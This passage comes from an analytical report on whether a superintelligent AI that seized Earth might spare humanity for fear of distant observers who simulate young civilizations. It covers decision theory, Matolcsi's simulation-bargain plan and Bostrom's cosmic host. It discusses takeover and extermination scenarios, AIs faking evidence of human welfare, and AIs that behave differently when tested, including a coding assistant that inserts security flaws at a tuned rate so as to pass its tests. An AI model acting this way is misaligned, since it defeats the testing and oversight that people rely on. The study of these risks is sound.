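# How distant observers could learn how AIs treat their creators without seeing it

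## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Many researchers who study the risks of such systems expect that if one took control of Earth and did not share human values, it would kill everyone, either because people were in its way or because it had other uses for the planet. A small literature, much of it on internet forums, explores a reason it might not. Civilizations elsewhere in the universe could one day learn how the AI treated the species that built it, and treat the AI accordingly.

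The hardest case for that idea is one in which an AI takes over Earth and either exterminates humanity or leaves it alone, and no signal of its choice ever reaches anyone. Billions of light-years away, a civilization that has never heard of Earth still forms a belief about AIs of this sort. It may have run detailed computer models of young civilizations and watched what their AIs did, or met a few AIs nearby and generalized from them. The question is whether that belief could give the AI on Earth a reason to let people live.

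In this report, "the Earth AI" means that AI, and an AI's "creators" are the species that builds it. Sparing the creators means leaving them alive and reasonably free after a takeover. The definition includes freedom because an AI could keep a human population at bare subsistence, or in conditions nobody would think worth living in, and few people would count that as sparing them. A distant observer is a civilization or AI elsewhere that never sees what happened on Earth but forms beliefs about it.

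### The argument from reputation

The argument usually assumes that the Earth AI may eventually meet another civilization. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues have proposed a "grabby aliens" model, in which fast-expanding civilizations are rare and so young that light from their expansion has not yet reached Earth. On that model, humanity is early and others should turn up later, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. The Earth AI does not have to believe the model, as long as it cannot rule out such a meeting.

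Suppose the AI exterminates its creators and others learn of it. They may conclude that it is ruthless, or bad at long-term planning, and shut it out of coalitions and agreements to share resources. Some of the AIs it meets might be loyal to their own creators and inclined to punish it. Extermination is also irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can change its mind later. An AI that could spread across galaxies would give up only one planet by sparing its creators, so sparing them looks worthwhile as insurance.

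Most of this is disputed. Sparing its creators may require an AI to give up more than a planet, because the survivors might build a second AI that competes with it. If sparing them takes little sacrifice, it is weak evidence of good character, much as a small donation from a billionaire is weak evidence of generosity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, have also argued that AIs which meet might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trust, in which case reputation would matter little. Defenders of the argument answer that an AI would expose its weaknesses by opening its mind to a stranger, and that a more advanced stranger could fake what it shows.

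Inspecting an AI's mind requires meeting it, though, and most of the supporting detail about coalitions and punishment also assumes a meeting. Defenders allow that aliens might infer how an AI treated humanity without witnessing it, but inference is a different mechanism and needs its own defense.

### Where the idea comes from

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it in 2007 on SL4, an early message board about future technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentioned it briefly in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "anthropic capture". In 2022 Soares argued against hopes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. The year 2024 brought a draft by Bostrom (2024), *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, about the beings whose preferences dominate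 at the largest scale, as well as Matolcsi's own post, which proposes that a successful future humanity reward simulated AIs for sparing their simulated creators. In November 2025 James_Miller and avturchin (2025) posted *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*. Two connected posts followed in 2026: *What can we say about the cosmic host*, which examines Bostrom's assumptions, and *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, which tests current language models on them. (ECL is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea of cooperating with distant agents because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents choose alike.)

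### Why nobody may ever see

Distance is the most obvious obstacle. James_Miller and avturchin want humanity to broadcast a warning while it still controls its transmitters. The message would ask recipients to treat an AI better if it treated its creators well, and promise that humanity will do the same for any AI the recipients build. They suggest aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a reply would arrive about five million years after the broadcast. Commenters objected that nobody knows where to point the transmitter and that the broadcast would take enormous energy. One asked how much power a broadcast in all directions would need to rise above the background noise while staying narrow enough in frequency to be obviously a signal.

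A defender of the proposal replied that the broadcast is really meant for the AI on Earth. Someone might shout through an open window that a man named Jack is in the room and about to kill them, not knowing whether the police are outside but hoping to influence what Jack does. This argument is better than the one about reception, and it works even if no message ever arrives, because it depends only on what the Earth AI believes. The broadcast would leave Earth before the takeover, so its recipients would learn the rule from it but not whether the AI followed the rule.

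The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so in standard cosmology a signal that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than roughly 16 billion light-years away, however powerful the transmitter. A place's causal reach is the region that signals or actions from that place can ever affect. Two civilizations outside each other's causal reach can never affect each other.

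This situation may be normal. Bostrom points out that a universe that is flat or open, homogeneous and simply connected is infinite, and so contains infinitely many civilizations. Only a finite number of them can fit inside Earth's causal reach. In such a universe, almost every observer who might ever hold an opinion about AIs like the Earth AI can never receive anything from Earth.

For nearer observers, the problem is that the Earth AI controls the evidence. After a takeover, it holds the archives and transmitters, and it can dismantle the planet for materials. Visitors who arrive a hundred million years later will find only what the AI chose to leave. The AI can't take back light that escaped during the takeover, but that light is very faint, and observers would have to be looking at Earth in the century when it reached them.

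The AI could also stage the evidence. It might keep a few people alive and force them to smile for the cameras, or kill everyone and fabricate the footage. If faking human well-being takes fewer resources than providing it, a purely self-interested AI will fake it. Observers who foresee this will disregard all such evidence, so an AI that spared its creators gains nothing by showing them off. The usual reply is that an honest AI has good reason to invite inspectors and keep durable records. But inspectors help only if they can make the trip, and forged records can last as long as true ones. Defenders of the reputational argument concede that this is one of its weaker points.

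An observer that relies only on evidence from elsewhere cannot be fooled by fake data from Earth. It could use a simulation, meaning a computer model of an emerging civilization detailed enough to contain its own people and the AI they build. Or it could use real cases nearer to it, including its own history.

In either case, the observer gets a kind-level estimate, which is a belief about how AIs of a certain kind usually behave rather than about what one particular AI did. Suppose an observer concludes that three in ten of the AIs that seize power from a species like humanity go on to spare it. That figure includes the Earth AI, and it stays at three in ten whether the Earth AI spared humanity or killed everyone. AIs of the same kind therefore share a reputation, and each is tempted to let the others earn it by sparing their creators.

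*What can we say about the cosmic host* sorts civilizations into those in contact, those that only infer each other's behavior from models, and those that can do neither. It treats coordination by inference as the most speculative way for shared norms to arise, because very different civilizations may reason differently, "making modelling unreliable and correlation weak," a caution that applies to this whole subject.

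### Three theories of rational choice

Whether the Earth AI should give in to the temptation depends on what makes a choice rational. Philosophers disagree about this and usually illustrate the disagreement with Newcomb's problem.

A predictor with an excellent record offers someone two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000, and the other is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box or take both. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, or left the box empty if it expected the person to take both.

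Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act that causes the best results. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) describes this as picking the act with the best distribution over outcomes while holding fixed the things outside one's control. The chooser can't control what is in the box, so the probability q that it contains the million is the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so under CDT one should take both.

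Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Here the probability of the million depends on the act, since taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then:

- taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

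Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this can seem strange in some moods, because the act cannot affect what is already in the box. But they point out that when you work out what you would get from an act, you want to consider only the worlds in which you perform it. The predictor also needs to be only slightly better than chance. If its accuracy is p, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever (2p − 1) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, which is true for any p above 50.05%. A very weak connection is therefore enough if the prize is large compared with what you give up for it. This matters for the Earth AI, whose connection with distant observers is weak at best.

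Functional decision theory (FDT), developed by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells an agent to choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. If the predictor made its forecast by modeling how the chooser decides, the procedure has already run once in the predictor's model, and its output there must match its output now. An agent following FDT therefore takes one box. The predictor's model can be crude. In *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, Soares imagines a lesser predictor, Omicron, who could never work out what a given person will draw on a sheet of paper but can easily work out whether that person will take one box. Omicron could well have modeled how the person decides a simple problem without modeling the whole person.

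EDT and FDT agree here but can disagree in other cases. Suppose the predictor ignored the chooser's reasoning and relied on a blood marker that happens to be common among people who take one box, and the chooser doesn't know whether they have it. A follower of EDT still takes one box, because that choice is evidence that they have the marker and so that the million is there. A follower of FDT takes both, because the blood test doesn't run the chooser's decision procedure.

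None of the three is generally accepted, and FDT has the least support among academic philosophers. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on it for a philosophy journal and later published his report, with a commentary, as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. He thinks the theory is wrong.

In the Earth AI's case, the distant observer takes the predictor's place. The $1,000 corresponds to what the AI would give up by sparing humanity, and the million to whatever the observer does for AIs it thinks well of. If the AI follows CDT and cannot causally affect the observer, it has no reason to make that sacrifice unless it suspects that it is in a simulation, where its conduct would causally affect whoever is watching. An AI that follows EDT or FDT might have a reason. The analogy is loose in one important respect,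 because Newcomb's predictor made a forecast about the particular chooser, whereas the distant observer has only an estimate for a kind of AI, and the Earth AI is one of the cases it covers.

### What has to be true

For inference at a distance to protect anyone on Earth, four links have to hold:

1. Distant observers exist, and they care how AIs treat their creators.
2. They can form an accurate estimate of it.
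3. That estimate is connected with the Earth AI's own choice.
4. Their response matters to the Earth AI.

The existence of observers is the easiest of these to grant, at least in an infinite universe. *What can we say about the cosmic host* cites work suggesting that intelligent life is the product of several extraordinarily improbable evolutionary steps. In infinite space, that rarity would make observers more distant, but they would still exist. Whether they care is much less certain. Bostrom suggests that they might care out of benevolence or for a strategic reason. One powerful being may want a weaker one to act in a certain way because a third party is modeling the weaker one and will respond to what it expects the weaker one to do. But *What can we say about the cosmic host* also collects reasons why advanced civilizations might take no interest in anyone else. They might hide for fear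 of attack, refrain from interfering on principle, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Even an engaged civilization could regard the fate of a biological species as a side issue. Australia and Japan, for example, have quarreled over whaling, but their relations depend mainly on other things.

Accuracy matters for more than the observers' own sake. If their beliefs are unrelated to how AIs really behave, then neither a single AI's behavior nor the pattern across all AIs affects what they believe, and an AI that understood this could ignore the observers.

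Theories of rational choice are needed to assess the connection with the Earth AI's own choice. For a follower of EDT, this connection is as strong as the evidential link, which is the difference between what the AI should expect of others if it spares its creators and what it should expect if it does not. *What can we say about the cosmic host* makes the related point that humanity's bargaining position may be worth little if the AI does not regard its treatment of humans as evidence about what similar AIs do elsewhere. The AI must also be uncertain about how those others behave, because if it already knows, its own decision gives it no new evidence about them.

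An observer outside the Earth AI's causal reach cannot respond by attacking it or sending it anything, but Bostrom describes how the observer might still influence it. If actors elsewhere care about places that a powerful being controls, the being can change things there based on its model of how those actors behave. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere in the universe, would value an observer's decision to make paperclips in a galaxy the AI can never visit. An AI that cares only about its own survival would gain nothing from that decision.

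A chain of reasoning like this can give the AI some reason to spare humanity even if every step is doubtful. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that interested observers exist, and a one in ten chance that their estimates are accurate if they do. Suppose also that sparing humanity raises by one percentage point the probability the Earth AI should assign to a favorable response from such observers. Multiplying these invented figures gives one in ten thousand. Sparing humanity would then be worthwhile if the response were worth more than ten thousand times what the AI gave up. For an AI that has billions of planets within reach and values resources anywhere, a reward of ten thousand planets is not absurd, provided that some observer would be willing to give it.

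## Learning by simulating emerging civilizations

An observer that will never receive anything from Earth can still simulate other civilizations. It would choose starting conditions for planets and species, run each history until an AI takes control, and record how that AI treats its creators. It would then weight the results by how common each starting condition is in the real universe. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* gives the most concrete version of running the histories and recording the AIs' behavior, as part of a reward scheme that begins with societies about to build advanced AI. An observer that wanted only information could leave out the rewards.

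### Running the histories

The observer could start by simulating bare planets and letting life evolve on them. This requires few assumptions about what intelligent species are like, but most of the planets might never get past microbes. Starting with a society that already has computers takes much less computation, because the period of interest may last only a few decades. But the designers then have to invent the species, its institutions and its methods of building AI, any of which could affect how the AI turns out. Matolcsi proposes the later start and, as a fallback, suggests setting aside real planets, letting biological life evolve there and monitoring everything with tiny robots. The fallback removes any doubt about whether a computer model is accurate, but it takes as long as evolution does.

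Many runs will end without a takeover. The species may die out, never build a powerful AI, or build one that shares its values. The observer needs those runs to learn how common takeovers are, but can learn how often AIs spare their creators only from the runs with a takeover.

Someone or some program then has to decide what counts as sparing the creators, whose species the observer has never met. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, faced a similar difficulty when considering an AI that copies whatever alien AIs build. In the sense that matters to people, a large human is more like a small human than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, but a crude physical measure might rank them the other way. A program that only checked whether the creators' bodies still existed might count frozen corpses as a success. A very advanced observer could probably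 avoid such mistakes, but it would have more trouble judging whether an unfamiliar species is reasonably free, and its own values would influence that judgment.

The observer also has to decide how long to watch, since an AI might leave its creators alone for a century and then take the planet for its own use. Matolcsi proposes looking for a commitment. The AI earns its reward by changing its own code so that it and its successors never harm people and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to keep them from wiping themselves out. The simulators can stop watching once they have checked how well the AI did this. Matolcsi grants that it may not be easy for an AI to bind its future self, since it would basically have to solve the same problem that its creators failed to solve when they built it.

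The last step is the weighting. For each kind of starting condition, let w be how common it is in the real universe, t the share of runs that end in a takeover, and s the share of those takeovers after which the AI spares its creators. The kind-level estimate is then

sum of (w × t × s) ÷ sum of (w × t)

Suppose simulated civilizations can have only two kinds of starting conditions. In the first, 10% of runs end in an AI takeover, and half of the AIs that take over spare their creators. In the second, 80% of runs end in a takeover, and one in eight of those AIs spares its creators. An observer that simulates each kind 1,000 times will see 900 takeovers, and the AI will spare its creators in 150 of them, or 17%. But if the first kind is twenty times as common in reality, the observer should count each run of that kind twenty times. The AI then spares its creators in 1,100 of 2,800 weighted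 takeovers, or 39%.

Astronomy can supply weights for stars and planets, but for species and societies the observer has little to go on except its own history and any neighbors it has met. More runs won't make up for this lack of evidence. If the true rate is 30%, a sample of 10,000 takeovers will typically give an estimate within half a percentage point of it, provided that the weights and the model are right. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct errors in the weights or the model.

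The runs do not have to reproduce any real history, however, because the observer only needs to know how often AIs treat their creators in a particular way. Tiny disturbances change who is born and who wins a war, so no simulation started millions of years back would arrive at the same people and the same AI. Similarly, a forecaster can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next April, but can say quite accurately how often it rains there in April.

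### Why an observer would model AIs it can't reach

Simulating civilizations takes resources, so observers would presumably need a reason to do it. Besides benevolence, Bostrom's draft on the cosmic host gives a strategic motive: one host may care how an AI acts because another host is modeling it.

For example, host A might have no interest in humanity but want host B to leave weak civilizations alone in some region that A values. B will do this only if powerful beings generally spare weak ones, and it models young AIs to find out whether they do. A therefore has a reason to hope that the Earth AI spares its creators, and to reward AIs of that kind if it finds from its own models that they do. Bostrom thinks links like these could help hosts coordinate even if they have very different final goals.

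A host's preferences influence the Earth AI only if the AI takes them into account, so each has to model the other. A host might simulate the Earth AI's first years in detail, but a young AI can't simulate a civilization far more advanced than itself. It would have to reason in general terms about what such civilizations are likely to want. If it reasons badly or never considers the matter, the host's simulation changes nothing on Earth.

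Bostrom also points out that a region can be outside a host's control for reasons other than distance. For example, a simulator might be able to intervene in its simulation but refrain because the experiment requires it. A young civilization may also build a superintelligence that later joins the cosmic host. If the Earth AI did so, it could one day run simulations of other AIs and decide how to respond to them.

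How much modeling the hosts would need to do depends partly on how varied AIs are. An AI could in principle have any goal, but Bostrom suggests that the failures that actually happen, across all civilizations, might nearly all be in the same direction. An observer could then learn most of what it wanted to know from a few hundred simulations. He offers this only as a possibility that nobody can yet rule out, because the mechanisms are poorly understood. If failures vary more than that, the observer will need many more simulations, and the weights will matter more.

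### Asking a modeled AI a question

An observer might not need to simulate a whole history. In the 2014 paper, Bostrom considers how to give an AI acceptable goals if its programmers can't specify human values. One of his ideas is to make the AI follow the instructions that alien AIs would give it if it asked. He imagines a screen appearing in front of an alien AI, on which a remote AI describes itself and asks for the source code of a program to run. The AI on Earth sends no actual message and instead uses its own model of alien AIs to work out what the alien AI would answer.

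A distant observer could describe a situation to its model of an AI that has just seized a planet, and work out what the AI would do with its creators. This would require no signal from the AI. The observer could test the same model on thousands of situations, varying one detail at a time, to find out what the AI's decision depends on. For example, it could change how many of the creators resisted the takeover, or how much the AI needed the planet's metal.

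Bostrom lists several things that his proposal would require, and most of them carry over:

- The modeler needs some way to pick out superintelligent agents within its model of the world.
- It needs an interface through which to put the question.
- It has to say exactly what it means for an AI to face a question that, in reality, hardly any AI ever faces.
- It has to combine the answers of many different AIs, and to count only those that arose independently. Otherwise an AI that made a billion copies of itself would get a billion votes.

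For an observer that only wants to measure behavior, the last of these mostly requires careful counting. The copies belong to one takeover, so they count as one case.

One weakness of this method is that, without a full history, the observer must write the AI's goals and habits of thought itself or take them from an AI it already knows. A history that starts from a young planet produces an AI through a long chain of causes, including the economics and politics of the species that built it. An AI's answers can also differ from what it would do, and an AI that suspected a test might give whatever answer it thought the questioner wanted.

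### The cost in computing

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated what it would take to simulate the whole mental history of humanity. Estimates for one human brain run from about 10^14 operations per second, based on how much computing it takes to replicate a piece of the retina, to about 10^17, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Bostrom assumes that 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, at 30 million seconds per year. That comes to 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life, and so:

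- low estimate: 1.5 × 10^20 × 10^14 = 1.5 × 10^34 operations
- high estimate: 1.5 × 10^20 × 10^17 = 1.5 × 10^37 operations

The paper gives the range as roughly 10^33 to 10^36, which is more than ten times too low given its own inputs, but the error doesn't change the conclusion. Bostrom cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second using designs that people already understand. Even at the high end of the corrected range, such a computer could simulate the whole history of human thought in about 15 millionths of a second, or about two trillion times a year.

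Those figures cover only brains. Bostrom argues that the rest of the world adds little to them, because a simulator can leave out most of it. The simulator can omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior, simulate distant stars only as they appear from the solar system, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody uses a microscope. If a person notices something odd, the simulator can edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and try again.

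He designed these shortcuts to make a simulation convincing to the people inside it. An observer that wants to learn how AIs behave also needs the simulation to be accurate, and some of the shortcuts make it less accurate. If the simulators edit an AI's mind whenever it notices an anomaly, they can't see what that AI would have done without the edit.

Computers are the exception to these savings. People build them to exploit microscopic processes in ways that give checkable results, so Bostrom thinks a simulation may have to track computers continuously, down to the individual logic element. In 2003 he could treat this as a small amount of extra computation, since all the computers on Earth were negligible by the simulators' standards. But he added in a note that simulating machines might eventually take more computation than simulating nervous systems. This is very likely to happen in a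 history that ends with a superintelligent AI.

The observer could save some computation by running the AI's program directly on its own hardware instead of simulating every circuit. It would still have to carry out the AI's computations, because there is generally no way to get the right output from a complicated program while skipping most of its steps. If the AI took over and built its own planet-sized computer, simulating one second of its thinking would take 10^42 operations, enough to simulate 67,000 complete histories of human thought. An observer with a million planet-sized computers could simulate at most a million such AIs at full speed, and doing so would use all its capacity. Bostrom says that simulating even one civilization at that level might be "prohibitively expensive", and that simulators might therefore switch a simulation off as its inhabitants approached it.

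The observer therefore has a strong reason to stop simulations early. Matolcsi's scheme deals with an AI that is just smart enough to take over the world and has had no time to build vastly more intelligent successors. If AIs settle the fate of their creators in the first weeks, the observer can learn the outcome from short simulations, which take little compute. But an AI might keep its creators in a reserve while it thinks for a thousand years, and the observer wouldn't have enough compute to find out what it concludes. The observer would then have to rely on an early commitment, as Matolcsi does, or on a simplified model of how mature AIs reason.

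### How specific the result can be

An observer that has never heard of Earth can't set out to simulate the Earth AI. It has to draw from all the AIs that civilizations might build, and it will almost never draw the Earth AI's exact code. Each unknown binary digit, or bit, halves its chance. With 100 unknown bits, the chance is about one in 10^30, and the code of any advanced AI is far longer than 100 bits.

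One commenter on Matolcsi's post used this to argue that his scheme would require impossibly many planets. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe which AI a civilization on Earth ends up with. The simulators would have to run 2^100 simulations to cover every possibility. If they gave away ten planets for each, as Matolcsi suggested, they would need about 10^31 planets. (The commenter's own figure was higher because of an arithmetic error.) All the ordinary matter in the observable universe would make fewer than 10^30 planets the size of Earth.

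Soares made a subtler version of the objection using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate branch of reality. Suppose that humanity survives in one branch and wants to help the people whom an AI killed in another. The survivors don't know what that AI wanted. It might have been paperclips, giant gold obelisks, or something else. They would also find it hard to tell civilizations that really existed and fell from plausible ones that never existed.

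Soares compared the observers' position to that of a physicist studying a gas. The physicist knows that the gas started in the corner of a box, but it has been bouncing around for 13 billion years since. Vastly more arrangements of the particles fit its measured temperature and pressure than could have come from that corner. Soares guessed that even a mature superintelligence might be 1,000 bits short of the precision it needed. Its offers would then be spread across so many imaginary AIs that a real one would get almost nothing.

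Matolcsi replied that nobody has to cover every possibility. Each surviving civilization can pick one AI at random, from a distribution that matches the AIs that civilizations actually build, and make its offer to that one. If one real AI in 2^100 has a certain set of goals, then about one offer in 2^100 will suit those goals, so the number of possible goals cancels out. The deal then depends on whether the surviving civilizations together offer more than the victorious AIs would have to give up. Another commenter made much the same point, that one civilization's wrong model of humanity will be a correct model of somebody else.

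Soares later withdrew the objection. While working out the terms of a bet Matolcsi had proposed, he accepted that the simulators' uncertainty does not by itself prevent the trade. The trade can work as long as the AIs cannot predict any difference between the goals of simulated AIs and those of real ones. He called part of his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect". A commenter, dxu, still disagreed, arguing that most of the histories in such a wide distribution would match nothing that exists anywhere, and that an ideal reasoner could use this to tell whether it was in a simulation. Soares granted that fooling a superintelligence would be hard in practice, but thought this mattered little. He still believed that aliens near Earth are more likely to matter, since they could buy a stored copy of humanity from the AI, for good or bad purposes.

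Most of that argument was about payment. The objection is even weaker if an observer only wants to know how AIs treat their creators. A pollster can estimate how millions of people will vote by interviewing a few thousand of them. Similarly, the observer's simulated AIs don't need to have the Earth AI's code, as long as they spare their creators about as often as real AIs do. Errors in the simulations matter when they are related to that behavior. Giving every simulated planet the wrong gravity probably wouldn't change the result much, but making every simulated species too cautious about AI might.

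The computing estimate roughly indicates how finely an observer could divide AIs into kinds. Suppose the observer describes each AI by 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether its creators trained it on their own writings or whether rival groups were racing to build it. That makes about a billion combinations. One planet-sized computer could simulate two trillion histories in a year, which would supply about 2,000 for each combination if all were equally common. With 40 features, there would be only about two histories for each. The estimate leaves out the computing needed to simulate the AIs themselves, so the real limit is lower. Even so, an observer could learn about kinds of AI much narrower than "AIs in general", though not nearly narrow enough to single out an individual program.

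A second reply to Soares is that many civilizations could form a pool by adopting a policy of helping each other's people. Those that kept control of their AIs would provide resources on behalf of those that lost it, and no member would need to know where Earth is. Soares doubts that the pool could provide enough, because the difficulties that defeat one civilization are likely to defeat the others. A similar problem applies to pooling knowledge. If many observers make different mistakes, their average will be better than most of their individual estimates, but averaging doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

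Distant AIs also do not need to know much about Earth to help. Bostrom notes in the 2014 paper that they may know nothing about the individuals who live here, and so could not do much for them directly. They could instead give Earth's AI a reason to help and leave the details to it. Earth's AI knows where the people are and what they need, so the distant AIs only have to get the general pattern right.

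### A toy simulation

People have tried something similar on a very small scale. *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes CosmoAgent, a system in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make decisions for imaginary civilizations. It models relations between civilizations, so it provides no evidence about whether AIs would spare their creators. But it illustrates how much a simulation's designers can influence its outcome.

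Each civilization has five resources: military capability, technology, production, consumption and storage. It also has one of three worldviews: pacifism, militarism or isolationism. Every round, the language model chooses how fast each resource grows and whether to befriend, cooperate with, reject or annihilate the civilizations it has discovered. A second program, the "secretary agent", checks that each decision fits the civilization's worldview and follows the rules. If it rejects three decisions in a row, the civilization keeps its previous settings.

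In one experiment, the researchers placed Earth among other civilizations, at least one of them militaristic, and tested whether it survived ten rounds. Militaristic civilizations attacked weaker ones, and Earth's chances fell sharply if it had a stronger militaristic neighbor. Xue and colleagues call this empirical support for the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning against announcing humanity's presence to aliens. But they write that a militaristic civilization "is programmed to" attack any weaker one it finds, and their instructions to the language model describe a universe in which every civilization is a hidden sniper and "we must strike first, or we will be eliminated." The simulation therefore shows what happens if some aliens behave this way, but it can't show whether any do.

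The researchers' main check on realism has the same problem. They compared production growth in their simulated civilizations with Earth's economic history and found similar curves, with long stretches of exponential growth. But the rules require the language model to multiply each resource by more than 1 every round. A resource that grows by a factor of 1.8 per round will be about 357 times as large after ten rounds, whatever the civilization is like. Because the simulation assumes exponential growth, finding it in the output is not evidence of realism.

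Some results were less predetermined. Isolationist civilizations, though instructed to stay hidden, sometimes made friendly approaches to neighbors that seemed harmless. The researchers also compared decisions made with up-to-date information and decisions made with information delayed by distance. Under the same rules, the civilizations behaved very differently depending on the language model used. The delay changed 62% of militaristic civilizations' public actions with GPT-4 and 37% with the older GPT-3.5. For isolationist civilizations, the figures were 49% and 18%.

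Xue and colleagues acknowledge that language models have an Earth-centered bias and that there are no data on real extraterrestrial civilizations to test the results against. Several of their civilizations, including the Klingons and the Borg, come from science fiction that will have been in the models' training data, so a model told to play the Klingons may be imitating their portrayal on television.

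An advanced observer would have far better tools, but it would still have to guess wherever its knowledge ran out. It could find out how much these guesses matter by changing its assumptions one at a time and rerunning the simulations. If the share of AIs that spare their creators stays near 30% whether the simulated species are solitary or social, and whether they build AI quickly or slowly, the estimate does not depend much on these guesses. If the share varies between 5% and 80%, the observer has learned which guesses matter and needs real cases to settle them.

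## Whether a simulated AI acts as an unwatched one would

An observer could simulate every detail of a planet correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the simulated AIs are being watched, unlike the Earth AI. The risk of error depends on whether a simulated AI knows it is being watched.

If the AI can tell that it is in a simulation, its behavior shows only how AIs act when someone is watching. If it can't tell, the results apply to real planets, because an AI there has the same evidence and will reason in the same way. But then the AI on the real planet can't tell either, so it has to allow that it may be in a simulation, where its treatment of its creators could lead the simulators to reward it or switch it off.

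Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example of the first case. Their software recognized emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example to introduce a general result. If an AI plans strategically, can tell tests from real use, and cares only about what happens in real use, then testing it gives no information about how it will behave there. A system can also behave differently in tests without intending to deceive. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers wanted to avoid digital organisms that copied themselves quickly, but measured the copying rate only at certain times. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly at those times and quickly at all others.

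Even if all the simulated AIs realized they were in a simulation, an observer could still learn from the results if many of them killed their creators. Assuming the AIs expect the observer to want the creators spared, those that kill while watched would probably also kill unwatched. The share that spare their creators in simulations is then an upper limit on the share that do so in reality.

For the second case, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues imagine a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and releases it only if it never inserts a security flaw. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. Suppose the AI wants to insert flaws, gains nothing from honest work, and can't tell a test from real use. Its best policy is to insert a flaw about once in every 1,000 tasks. That gives it a 37% chance of passing all the tests and being released, in which case it will insert about ten flaws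 in 10,000 tasks and behave well in the other 99.9%.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these effects screening and discipline. They find that a developer who commits to a testing plan can make either effect as strong as it likes by adding tests. Even a few simulations help. In an example from *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), the developer simulates an agent with probability 4/5, at most twice, and deploys it only if it behaved as intended. Although the agent gets ten times as much from misbehaving as from behaving, it behaves well most of the time.

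Discipline is the effect that could protect people on Earth. An AI on a real planet would spare them because it thinks it might be in a simulation, and even an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) could accept that reason.

But the coding assistant has a reason to pass its tests, since passing gets it released. A distant observer's simulated AIs gain nothing by sparing their creators unless the observer offers them something in return. An observer that only wants data and never rewards or punishes anyone gives AIs no reason to behave well, although an AI might not know it has that kind of observer.

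### Matolcsi's proposal

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* gives the most detailed plan for an observer that does offer something. The simulators are a future humanity, or a civilization much like it, that has built a superintelligence sharing its values and has spread through a large part of the universe. This civilization uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate societies about to build advanced AI, and waits for AIs to take over.

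To earn the reward, an AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then alter its own code to make the billion-year commitment described in the previous section. If the simulators are satisfied, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, which it may use however it likes, except to torture sentient beings. If it harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before making that commitment, they stop it, and the most it can then expect is a server to run on.

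Ten planets is the basic rate. Matolcsi would adjust it according to what the AI does:

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves humanity alone | 10 planets, reduced in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over |
| Also makes improvements on Earth that Matolcsi approves of and the inhabitants don't really object to | 10 more |
| Kills many people but permanently leaves some population alive and free | at least 2 |
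| Kills everyone physically but runs copies of their minds in a virtual world | 2, if the copies have experiences like those of the originals |

Soares argued that people can't specify what they want precisely enough to bargain for it. Matolcsi thinks this bargain doesn't require that precision. During training, an AI learns to predict which actions will get a high rating. An AI that thinks it is in a simulation must similarly predict what the simulators will reward, which is harder, but leaving people alone is a fairly obvious guess.

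Planets may have little value to an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task, so Matolcsi proposes different terms for it. The AI would be guaranteed survival if it handed power to a successor that shares human values, but would have a 50% chance if it only spared people and at most a 25% chance if it didn't cooperate.

The ban on testing is essential to the plan. If an AI could find out without penalty whether it was in a simulation, it would spare its creators and collect the ten planets if it was, and kill them and take Earth if it wasn't. The ban forces the AI to choose before it knows. Once it has bound itself, it is free to spread across the galaxies. It will become more confident that it is real as it spreads, because simulators would be unlikely to simulate so much space, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

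This depends on an AI that is clever enough to bind itself permanently but not clever enough to recognize that it is in a simulation. Matolcsi lets the AI take as long as it needs to work out how to bind itself. But an AI that spends years studying how to control its successors may become much more intelligent in the process, and may learn a good deal about its surroundings without trying to.

### The break-even probability

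Consider an AI that values planets in proportion to their number, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible. Let p be the probability it assigns to being in a simulation of Matolcsi's kind. The payoffs, in planets, are:

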